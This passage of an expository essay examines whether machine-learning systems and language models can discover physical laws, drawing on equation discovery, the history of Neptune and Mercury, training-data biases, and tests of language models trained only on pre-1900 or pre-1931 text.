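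Such formulas can work better than neural networks in new conditions. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) reports that a learned closure for a simplified type of turbulence matched deep networks on familiar cases and generalised better. Learned formulas can also lack terms that theory includes. *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026) compared a learned formula for ocean eddies with one based on theory. The theoretical formula contained a term for change over time, which the program had not found because the data were saved too infrequently.

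For clouds, the hand-made part is the fraction of a cell that they cover. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, searched for a formula in the output of global simulations fine enough to show individual storms, and required it to satisfy physical constraints. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model* (2025) then adjusted its constants inside a climate model called ICON-A. At a temperature of 257 kelvin, and where humidity does not change with height, the adjusted formula is

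cover = 0.118 + 1.234h + 2.825h² − 1 / (w/1.47 + i/0.344 + 0.615)

Here h is the relative humidity minus 0.6025, and w and i are the milligrams of cloud water and cloud ice per kilogram of air. At 90 per cent humidity with 10 milligrams of water and no ice, the formula gives clouds over 60 per cent of the cell. With 1 milligram of water, the result is slightly below zero, which means a clear sky. A formula based on humidity alone would give the same cover in both cases. Another term, which is zero in these examples, adds cover where humidity changes sharply with height.

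The researchers adjusted the constants inside a climate model, so the values may compensate for errors elsewhere in that model as well as describe clouds. In both the ocean and the cloud studies, researchers used a finer simulation to correct a coarser one, so the search could not have revealed an error that the two simulations shared. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), a review, describes such work as valuable for supplying missing terms, not for replacing established laws.

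### Laws for steel, lithium and rubber

Engineers have a similar problem with solids. Newton's laws determine how a loaded beam moves only if one also knows how its material responds to force, and the rule for that response is called a constitutive law. The simplest is Hooke's law, by which stress (force per unit area) is proportional to strain (the fraction by which the material stretches). It fails when a metal starts to bend permanently. Engineers then use formulas such as

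stress = A + B × strainⁿ

with A, B and n fitted to each metal, and further terms for temperature and speed of deformation.

In *Beyond empirical models*, Xu, Chen and Zhang (2025) presented a program that searches for constitutive laws, and *Science Advances* published the work in September 2026. In the report *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律*, Chen (2026) explains that the researchers developed the program because experts' formulas, though simple, often fail outside the range of the experiments used to calibrate them, and because the assumptions and intuition behind those formulas limit the search for better ones.

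The program, GraphED, represents a formula as a network of points and arrows. The points are variables and operations, and the arrows show the order of calculation. Each arrow can carry a number, which is either a fixed constant or a property that differs between materials. For the formula above, the program would look for the form of the equation while fitting a separate A, B and n to each metal. A template keeps the program from nesting operations too deeply.

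GraphED's formulas outperformed traditional ones on experimental data for alloy steel, lithium metal and oil-filled rubber. As with the falling balls, requiring the same form to fit many datasets helps prevent terms that only fit the noise in one of them. Because the data came from real materials, the improvement is also stronger evidence about nature than a match with a simulation would be. But a better formula for steel does not by itself show which physical assumption behind the old formula was wrong.

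### Neptune, Vulcan and the orbit of Mercury

Astronomers faced the same difficulty in the nineteenth century, when two planets departed from their predicted paths. By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes, or a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, from its position in the astronomical tables. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently assumed that Newton's law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched where Le Verrier had told him to look and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

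The residual in Uranus's motion only partly determined the new planet's orbit and mass. Adams and Le Verrier both used the Titius–Bode rule to guess its distance, but the rule fails for Neptune. Le Verrier's final orbit was a fifth too large, and his estimate of the planet's mass was about twice the actual value. He still got its direction right because a heavier planet farther away would have pulled on Uranus in nearly the same way over the years in question.

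Le Verrier then studied Mercury, whose elliptical orbit slowly turns. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this turning per century. In 1859 he reported that another 38 were unexplained, and later astronomers raised the figure to 43. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, without a confirmed sighting.

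There were other ways to account for the same 43 arcseconds, and each had consequences elsewhere:

| Explanation | What else it implies | What astronomers found |
|---|---|---|
| A planet inside Mercury's orbit | It should be visible in eclipses or when crossing the Sun | No confirmed sighting |
| Venus is more than a tenth heavier than believed | It should disturb the Earth's orbit more | The Earth's orbit showed no such disturbance |
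| Gravity weakens as 1/r^2.00000016 | The Moon's orbit should turn by about 140 extra arcseconds per century | The Moon's motion left no room for this |
| General relativity | The Sun should bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds | Measurements at the 1919 eclipse agreed |

The third explanation was Asaph Hall's, from 1894. He chose the exponent to fit Mercury, just as others could choose Vulcan's mass. Einstein had no such freedom in 1915. His theory gives the extra turning per orbit as

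6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where c is the speed of light and a and e are the size and stretch of the ellipse. Astronomers already knew all these values, and together they give 43 arcseconds per century.

A discrepancy model fitted to Mercury's orbit would have absorbed the 43 arcseconds and predicted the planet's position well, whichever explanation was true. A program limited to force laws of the form 1/r^n would have returned an exponent close to Hall's. In both cases, researchers could not have determined from the residual alone whether to look for a new object, a wrong measurement or a new theory.

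### From a residual to a discovery

A residual is worth explaining only if it is larger than the errors in the data and in everything subtracted to obtain it. If astronomers had underestimated the pull of the other planets by 8 per cent, that error would have accounted for Mercury's 43 arcseconds. The basketball's residual is no larger than the corresponding errors. In the dust experiment, a simulation with standard charges provided a similar check by showing what the method would have found if there had been nothing new.

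The next step is to test the suspected cause by changing it. If air causes the gap in the falling-ball data, the gap should disappear in a vacuum and grow in a denser fluid. De Silva and colleagues propose dropping balls in water and varying their size, mass and surface one at a time. For dust, the exponent is already known to change with pressure, which suggests that the gas is involved, but pressure alters the plasma in several ways at once.

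Galle confirmed Neptune's existence by observing it. Mercury's residual precession became evidence for general relativity because the theory gave the right value without being adjusted to fit it, and also predicted the bending of starlight. The dust experiment has no comparable confirmation yet. A theory of how the particles charge would have to yield the measured exponents at each pressure and then predict the exponent for an unmeasured case, such as a different gas.

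## The assumptions that learning systems bring with them

Astronomers searched for Vulcan because they assumed that Newton's law was exactly right. The fourth premise of the argument for machine-made laws is that a learner would have no such human assumptions. A learner with no assumptions at all could not predict anything it had not already seen, so the premise can only mean that a machine's assumptions differ from ours. Whether they differ depends largely on where the machine's assumptions come from.

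### Three points and two curves

Suppose that a falling stone has covered 0 metres at the start, 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two. Two curves pass exactly through these three points:

d = 4.9t²

d = 7.9t² − 2t − t³

After three seconds, the first gives 44.1 metres and the second 38.1. There are endless other candidates, because

d = 4.9t² + c·t(t − 1)(t − 2)

fits the three points for any number c. The last term is zero at each of them, but at three seconds it adds 6c, so some value of c gives any distance one likes. A learner that treated all values of c alike would know nothing about the fourth point. To predict 44.1 metres it has to favour c = 0, perhaps because that formula is shorter or because it assumes constant acceleration.

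According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, every learning method does equally well on cases outside the data when its performance is averaged over all the rules that might have produced the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any method that guesses each morning's result from the earlier ones gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one. This holds even for a method that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far, because each pattern of right and wrong guesses corresponds to exactly one history.

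The theorem also applies to scientific testing. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation: they hold back some data and keep the method that predicts them best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes a scientist who keeps the worst method instead. Averaged over all possible rules, this scientist does as well as one who keeps the best. Wolpert concludes that a method succeeds to the extent that it is "aligned" with the world, and that preferring cross-validation is itself an assumption about the world, though one that nobody disputes.

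Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to averaging over all histories with equal weight, because this assumes a world in which the past gives no information about the future, where every method is bound to be equally useless. They defend the weaker claim that for any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another method succeeds. They add that many standard methods use a set of candidate rules as well as data, and can be shown to do well relative to that set. Yuan and Liu's theorem about recovering laws is a guarantee of this kind.

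Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that one bias, a preference for rules with short descriptions, would suit every interesting problem. Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution of problems. Both sides therefore accept that a learner needs a bias, but they disagree about whether a single bias is good enough for everything worth learning.

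### Human models in the training data

Some of a learner's assumptions come from its design. For example, the length of a network's history led it to either Kepler's description or Newton's, and Eureqa's scoring rule contained Hamilton's equations. Other assumptions come from the data. A learner trained on a simulation, like the one that produced the dark-matter formula, can't discover that the simulator's law is wrong. A Newtonian simulation of Mercury, for example, would lack the 43 arcseconds per century of precession that Newton's law doesn't explain.

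Networks that predict the properties of materials have the same limitation. Most learn from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 scientific models, many of which had learned from such calculations. The energies came from versions of the theory with different zero points. Before comparing the models' accuracy, the researchers therefore had to subtract the part of each energy that depended only on the number of atoms of each element.

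Weather records look more like direct observation, but most forecasting networks learn from a reanalysis such as ERA5. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes these datasets as reconstructions of the atmosphere on a regular grid, which merge scattered observations with a forecast from a physics model. In the simplest case the merging is a weighted average. Suppose that the model forecasts 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, while a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. The weights are one over the square of each error, so the recorded temperature is

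(10 × 1 + 13 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 10.6 °C

The result is much closer to the forecast than to the thermometer. Far from any instrument, the record is nearly all forecast.

In the tests, Pangu-Weather's winds settled into balance with the pressure, as winds do in real air. But Pangu-Weather learned from ERA5, which was produced using a physics model that behaves the same way, so we can't tell from the tests whether the network learned this behavior from the real atmosphere or from the model. The tests show that a network can learn physics from its training data, but not that it could have done so from measurements alone.

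Errors in the physics model carry over too. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) retrained the European network AIFS on satellite-based rainfall instead of ERA5's rainfall, which has well-known biases. The new version's probabilistic forecasts were 19 per cent more accurate worldwide. For seven of ten Indian tropical storms, it gave the best forecast of where at least 150 millimetres of rain would fall. The leading physics model was best for two and the original AIFS for one. The original network had apparently learned some of ERA5's errors.

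Developers are trying to rely less on reanalysis. In May 2026, *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* reported that systems built on observations alone still lagged well behind conventional forecasting. In September 2026, *WeatherNext 3* described a network that takes in and predicts raw observations and set new records on tests against both observations and analyses.

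Even raw observations depend on earlier theory. A satellite records radiation, and estimating rainfall from that reading requires a theory of how air and water emit and absorb radiation. Units can also hide a law. Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If the speed of light changed, its value in metres per second would stay the same by definition, and a learner given only distances in metres would find solid rods changing length.

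Astronomers encountered this problem with clocks. They used to keep time by the Earth's rotation, which is slightly irregular. As a result, the Moon, the Sun and the planets all appeared to run ahead or fall behind together, each in proportion to its speed. A learning system that assumed the clock was accurate could have fitted a separate correction to each body. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that a single correction to the clock accounted for all the discrepancies.

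### Learning the standard cosmology first

A simplified model can also bias a learner that later receives better data. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues measured this effect in cosmology in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (2025; published in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* in 2026). The standard model of cosmology describes a universe of ordinary matter, dark matter and a constant dark energy. Physicists want to test additions to it, such as neutrinos with mass, but simulations with these additions take a lot of computation. The researchers therefore used transfer learning, which meant training a network on standard simulations that take less computation, then fine-tuning it on a few simulations with the additions.

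The network received the matter power spectrum, 79 numbers that describe how strongly matter clumps at different length scales. It used these to estimate the properties of the simulated universe, including σ₈, which measures the overall strength of the clumping. The researchers pretrained it on 22,000 simulations that were simplified by treating neutrinos as massless, although experiments have shown that neutrinos have mass.

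| Addition to the standard model | Simulations with the addition | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrino mass, ordinary power spectrum | 2,000 | Almost ten times fewer simulations for the same total error; little or no benefit for neutrino mass or σ₈ |
| Neutrino mass, marked power spectrum | 2,000 | Lower total error, but larger errors in neutrino mass and σ₈ when simulations were few |
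| Modified gravity | 2,048 | Lower total error; almost no change for the strength of the modification |
| Unusual patterns in the early universe, "equilateral" type | 1,000 | Better results for most quantities, including the strength of the pattern |
| Unusual patterns, "local" type | 1,000 | No benefit, because the standard quantities never varied |

The tenfold saving applies to the total error over all the quantities. Most of the improvement was in quantities that the standard model already contains, so we can infer little from the saving about how quickly the network could recognise something new.

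The marked power spectrum weights matter by the density of its surroundings, which makes it much more sensitive to neutrino mass. With this better evidence, pretraining did harm, a result known as negative transfer. Neutrinos move too fast to gather in small clumps, so giving them mass weakens clumping at small scales. A lower σ₈ has a similar effect. Simplified numbers show how this misleads the network. Let the large-scale and small-scale clumping be

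L = σ,  S = σ − 0.2m

where σ stands for σ₈ and m for the neutrino mass. In the standard simulations m is zero, so S is a perfectly good guide to σ, and the network learns to use it. In a universe with σ = 0.8 and m = 0.5, S is 0.7, and the network reports that σ is 0.7. It has put the effect of the neutrinos down to the cause it knows. To get both quantities right, it has to take σ from L and the neutrino mass from the difference between L and S.

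Krishnaraj and colleagues found such a change when they examined which parts of the spectrum the network relied on. After fine-tuning on 50 simulations with massive neutrinos, the network used small scales to estimate neutrino mass and relied more on large scales to estimate σ₈. It had to unlearn its first rule to make this change. The News International's *Scientists say AI can find new Physics faster but not without risks* (2026) quotes Krishnaraj as saying that negative transfer "is not random" and comes from physical effects that resemble each other.

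Part of the remedy was to include a spare output during pretraining, as the best networks did, and give it no task until the new quantity was introduced. When the researchers instead froze the pretrained network and trained only a new final part, even the total error was higher than without pretraining, unless they had fewer than about 100 simulations. These results come only from simulations, so they show how a bias can arise but don't establish that one has hidden anything in real surveys.

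Pretraining on a simplified model does not always have this drawback. *FastPM* (2026) reports that networks pretrained on fast, approximate simulations needed only 5 to 15 per cent as many accurate ones. The fast simulations contained no gas physics, yet pretraining on them cut the computation needed about fivefold when the target was a full simulation with gas. The effect of pretraining apparently depends on whether the missing physics looks like something the simplified model already explains.

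### Whether different learners would agree

If a machine's assumptions came only from its builders, two machines with different builders might reach different physics. Some researchers hold instead that the pressure to predict leads every capable learner to the same model of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) lists three reasons behind the hypothesis: a network with more varied tasks has to capture more about the world, a larger network is more likely to find the best solution, and networks favour simple solutions.

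Orbits support the first reason well because more varied orbits rule out more force laws. But the reason applies only to laws that make different predictions. Variables that carry the same information cannot be distinguished by prediction alone, no matter how many tasks there are, so learners may still use different concepts.

The evidence for convergence is also weaker than it first seemed. Researchers usually give two networks matching inputs, such as a picture and its caption, and compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks score higher on many such comparisons even when they have nothing in common. One cause is that researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers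 have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues measured the similarity that remained after they shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer matched captions, and corrected for it. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared, though networks still tended to agree on which inputs are near neighbours.

Edamadaka and colleagues compared only the last hidden layer of each model, which avoided the problem of layers matching by chance. For materials, the better a model predicted energies, the more closely its representation resembled that of the best model. They take this as a sign that the models are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality". But two models of different design trained on the same dataset had more similar representations than two models of the same design trained on different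 datasets. For molecules very unlike the training data, the models instead grouped by design, and nearly all of them had lost important information.

These results fit the opposing view, presented in the online essay *An Ontology of Representations*, that networks converge because they share training data and inductive biases. Shared data cannot be the whole explanation, because models that read molecules as strings of text, without any calculated energies, also resembled models that learned from atoms' positions. But chemists devised both formats to record much the same facts about how atoms join together. The materials models could as easily share a representation of density functional theory as one of nature.

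### Two AI scientists

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested whether networks converge on the same theory, instead of the same representation. Their networks predicted accelerations from positions x and velocities y. Each network learned a separate function S for each physical system and a final layer, shared by all the systems, that combined 172 terms built from x, y and the derivatives of S. The theories this layer could express included Hamiltonian mechanics, in which S is the energy, and Lagrangian mechanics, in which S is the Lagrangian. For a spring, both give the right acceleration.

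A single network trained on a spring used about 42 of the 172 terms, because many of them are equivalent for such a simple system. Fu and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting values, on a growing list of systems: a spring, a pendulum, a body under gravity, a spring at speeds close to that of light, and two invented systems. Some networks that had fitted the spring failed on a later system, and those that succeeded used fewer terms as the list grew. More than 90 per cent learned a function S like the Hamiltonian one when trained on only the spring or the pendulum, but most switched to the Lagrangian one with harder systems.

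Fu and colleagues' short answer is that AI scientists do agree, but the experiment left little room for disagreement. The networks shared a design, their data and a list of terms, and every theory they could learn had to come from a single function S. The choice of coordinates also determined in advance which theory would succeed. The networks received velocities, but Hamilton's equations need momentum, which is not proportional to velocity near the speed of light. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the switch away from Hamilton's equations is therefore not very surprising. The experiment is better evidence that more varied data eliminate rival theories than that independent learners would arrive at the same theory.

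A stronger test would vary what the learners can sense. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, another online essay, predicts that aliens in our universe would discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects, but would share our categories such as solids and liquids only if they lived at a similar scale to ours and acted in similar surroundings. An agent that relied on sonar would form different concepts from one that relied on sight.

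### Physics in other concepts

People who hope for an "alien" physics would welcome such differences. They propose treating laws as ways of compressing measurements. A learner would fill in missing measurements as accurately and efficiently as it could, without being asked for forces or energies, and would keep several equally good theories instead of one. It might then make little use of force, or describe motion in seconds per metre instead of metres per second.

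That last quantity, called slowness, shows what a change of concept can do. When a wave passes from one material to another, it bends so that

s₁ sin θ₁ = s₂ sin θ₂

where s is its slowness in each material and θ its angle from the perpendicular. The time along any path is the sum of slowness times distance, and seismologists use the quantity for this reason. For someone walking through a moving train, however, speeds are simpler. A walker at 1 metre per second on a train at 4 moves at 5, while slownesses of 1 and 0.25 combine to give 0.2 through the formula 1/(1/s₁ + 1/s₂). And a body at rest has an infinite slowness. Neither quantity is more correct, and translating between them reveals no error in either.

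Supporters point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games and beat an earlier version trained on them. It could learn this way because the rules of Go are exact and let it generate unlimited games. A physics learner can get unlimited data only from a simulator, which already contains a physical law written by humans, or from experiments, which are slow and rely on human-built instruments.

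An equally accurate theory with different concepts might suggest what to investigate next, even though it would not expose a simplification. Lagrange's version of mechanics gives the same orbits as Newton's, but in the 1940s Richard Feynman used the Lagrangian to build a formulation of quantum mechanics in which forces are not central.

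## Language models asked to find laws

A language model is about the least likely learner to develop a physics free of human concepts, because it learns by predicting the next word of human writing. It starts out with concepts such as force and energy, and with the contents of most textbooks. This may help it reason towards a new law from existing work, as physicists do. But when it states a known law, it may only be repeating it from its training data.

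*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a language model's answers can depend on memory. A model with 20 billion parameters received five pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one in each pair that reinterprets the known facts. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, one came from astronomy, one came from the study of crystals, and two were made up. The model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials with the usual names, but in only 48 per cent with neutral labels, no better than guessing. It was always right on the relativity pair, with or without the usual names, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. On the other four pairs, it was right in only 17 of 48 trials with neutral labels.

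Researchers have tried to prevent language models from simply recalling known laws from their training data. Some train models only on texts older than the discovery, and others invent worlds whose laws appear in no textbook.

### The 1911 test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would count success as artificial general intelligence (AGI). *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives a different version, in which the cut-off is 1901 and the goal is to reproduce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

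The cut-off year changes what the model has to find. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that led him to general relativity, that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. He had also used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only about half the right amount. A model with everything written up to 1911 would start with that idea, but would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it. With a 1901 cut-off, it would have to come up with special relativity first.

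Unlike Yudkowsky's superintelligence with three frames of a falling apple, such a model would at least have centuries of recorded experiments to work from.

### A model that knows nothing after 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 to try something similar. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of old text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, lists the later stages of training. Hla trained the model further on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics examples, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts in the last stage described observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and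 radioactive decay, and the model had to work out why its physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on physics, on a scale the description does not define, and a later version did better.

The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, summarising an article in *Nature*, reports that the model mostly failed. It usually imitated the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the observations to one another. Even when Hla supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, the model did not arrive at general relativity.

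Its best answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's explanation of 1905 but lacks the part that makes it a law. Einstein proposed that each pulse has an energy proportional to the light's frequency ν, and that one electron absorbs one pulse. The greatest energy with which an electron can leave the metal is then

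K = hν − W

where h is Planck's constant and W is the energy needed to escape. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. Violet light has 3.1 electronvolts per pulse, so electrons leave with up to 0.8. Red light has only 1.8, so it releases none, however bright it is. Without the link between energy and frequency, independent pulses explain none of this. The idea was also available before 1900, since old books describe Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles.

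Reinforcement learning may have given the model knowledge that the cut-off was meant to exclude. Whoever decides today which answers deserve a high score knows what Einstein found. If answers that mention separate pulses score higher, the model learns to mention them, even though its training texts included nothing about quanta.

### Later knowledge in old books

*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stricter version of the model and notes that the standard version was trained on 22 billion tokens that included some text from after 1900.

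Larger models have the same problem. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They built a filter to remove documents containing anachronisms, but the model could still name the American president of 1936 and some of his laws, and give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can enter the training data when an old document has the wrong date in the catalogue or includes a modern introduction or footnotes.

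Converting page scans into text can introduce further errors. Older programs make so many mistakes that, for the same amount of computation, a model learns only 30 per cent as well from their output as from human transcriptions. Simple corrections raise this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI-based programs are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these programs sometimes insert modern facts.

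In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from its 54 billion tokens of training text. Most developers use examples from a modern chatbot to teach a model to answer questions, which brings in modern ideas. Luo and colleagues instead required every word of an example answer to come from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

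They then checked for leaks with descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that assigns a text the probability p needs −log₂ p bits to encode it, so unexpected texts take more bits. The historical models needed more bits for events after their cut-off dates, whereas a modern model needed about the same for all periods. This shows that the cut-offs broadly worked, but the check could not rule out a leak about relativity in particular, because a single page on Einstein would hardly change an average over centuries of events.

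### What a small model's failure can show

The historical models also fail at much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues tested them on school science questions, most of which have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
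| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

These scores are for the basic models, before any special training in physics. Some questions involve things unknown in 1900, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that can only guess at the harder school questions is unlikely to find quantum theory. GPT-1900 can also handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words, while Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years.

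If a small model trained on a clean library reached relativity, that would be strong evidence that language models can find laws, but we could infer very little from its failure about models trained on hundreds of times as much text. Larger models do better, at least at simpler skills. When Levine and colleagues showed their models a few examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, the larger models wrote more correct new ones. All the correct programs were still very simple. In the most interesting case, the model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

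The 1911 test may never be possible on a model as large as today's best. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, but recent models train on tens of trillions. The texts collected so far are also poorly suited to the test because they are almost entirely in English. Einstein, Planck and Minkowski published in German, and Einstein learned the mathematics of curved spaces partly from a paper in French by Ricci and Levi-Civita.

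One way around the shortage is to take newer writing and remove every mention of the discovery. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, tried this with the idea that the Earth moves. He filtered modern astronomy out of general literature, trained a very small model (110 million parameters) on what remained, then fine-tuned a copy on works from before Copernicus. The fine-tuned model mentioned the Earth's motion in 5.7 per cent of its answers, in passages that were mostly incoherent. But the model without the old astronomy did so in 8.3 per cent, so these statements can't have been conclusions from astronomical descriptions. Some may have come from passages that the filter missed. The old astronomy also contained the idea, because Ptolemy and Aristotle discuss a moving Earth to reject it.

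### Worlds with invented laws

A model cannot remember a law that nobody has ever written down. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, therefore described invented worlds to three of the leading models of spring 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, F = mv, instead of mass times acceleration. The descriptions used everyday language and avoided terms from modern physics. Each trial had four stages:

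1. The model reads 10 to 12 observations and proposes rules that explain them.
2. It rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. It uses them to predict quantities in new situations.
4. It reviews its work and says which step, if any, contains an error.

Each stage ran in a fresh session, where the model saw only the text it had produced earlier. Two language models graded the answers, and a person decided when they disagreed too much. A trial counted as a success only if it passed all of the first three stages.

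Under the invented law, a body with a mass of 2 pushed by a steady force of 6 units moves at speed 3 for as long as the force lasts. It covers 12 units of distance in 4 seconds and 24 in 8 seconds. In ordinary physics it would accelerate, covering 24 units in 4 seconds and 96 in 8. Doubling the time therefore doubles the distance under the invented law and quadruples it under the real one, though a prediction that the body will merely go farther is correct under both.

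The models succeeded in 6 of 15 trials with F = mv and in 6 of 15 with Aristotle's mechanics. They failed all 15 trials in Decay World, which changed the laws in four areas of physics. There they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the ratio wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model found none when it reviewed its work.

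The slips suggest that knowledge of real physics can make it harder to find a different law. A person trained in physics might make the same mistake, but Zhang gives no human results for comparison. The successes are also hard to interpret, because F = mv is somewhat familiar. It resembles Aristotle's view that a body moves only while something pushes it, and it roughly describes how things move through honey. With only 15 attempts, 6 of them successful, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 68 per cent. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than earlier models on Raju's unpublished physics problems.

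### Choosing the experiments

The models in Zhang's test could only read and could not run experiments. Other benchmarks, such as NewtonBench, alter a textbook law and let the model choose the settings of simulated experiments before it proposes a formula. This is closer to what physicists do, and it tests whether a model chooses experiments that could contradict the law it learned in training.

Suppose that the altered law of gravitation is

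F = m₁m₂ / r^1.5

A model that sets both masses and the distance to 1 measures a force of 1. Doubling one mass doubles the force, as in the real law. Doubling the distance reduces the force to 0.354, whereas the real law would give 0.25. A model that stopped after varying the masses would incorrectly report Newton's law from memory.

Even the measurement at distance 2 does not identify the law. A force that falls off as e^(−0.347(r − 1))/r also equals 1 at distance 1 and 0.354 at distance 2. At distance 4, the power law gives 0.125 and the exponential formula gives 0.088. To choose that third distance, the model has to come up with a rival to its own answer. The program of Abhyankar and colleagues does this automatically with the equations it has fitted. A language model might also suggest rivals that are not on any list, because its training text covers many kinds of force.

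Invented worlds also have a limit as tests, because people write the altered laws, usually by changing an exponent or swapping one familiar quantity for another. A model can succeed by searching among such changes, without needing a new idea like the curvature of space.

### Zahavy's argument about axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot supply such ideas. The title of his paper is also its conclusion: Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, takes the jump from a letter in which Einstein drew the path from experience to the axioms of a theory. The argument runs as follows:

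1. A scientist goes from experience to axioms by a jump, and from axioms to testable consequences by deduction.
2. Language models are good at induction, which means finding general rules in many examples, and they are rapidly getting better at deduction.
3. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there were too few observations that pointed to it.
4. Deduction could not have produced its axioms, because axioms are what a deduction starts from.
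5. Einstein therefore needed a third kind of inference, abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He did this by imagining physical experiences, such as being in a falling lift.
6. Language models have only words, with no physical experience behind them, so they cannot make this step.

Zahavy suggests combining them with world models that simulate physical situations consistently.

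He argues against the view, associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is compression. On this view, a scientist looks for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. Solomonoff induction is based on the same preference for short programs.

General relativity is a difficult case for the compression view. Before 1915, the main misfit between Newton's theory and the planets was Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century. One could keep Newton's theory and add this number as a correction, which takes about 7 bits (enough to specify a whole number from 0 to 127). General relativity saves those bits because it gives the 43 without any adjustment, but its equations take far more than 7 extra bits to write down. A program that compressed only the planetary data would have kept Newton's law and the correction.

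Zahavy also points to the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory already covers all these measurements with one short statement that the two are equal, so explaining why they are equal would compress the data only slightly more.

Premise 3 is therefore largely right. Einstein did not get his axioms from data, but data helped him reject wrong ones. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an early version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version.

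### Replies to Zahavy

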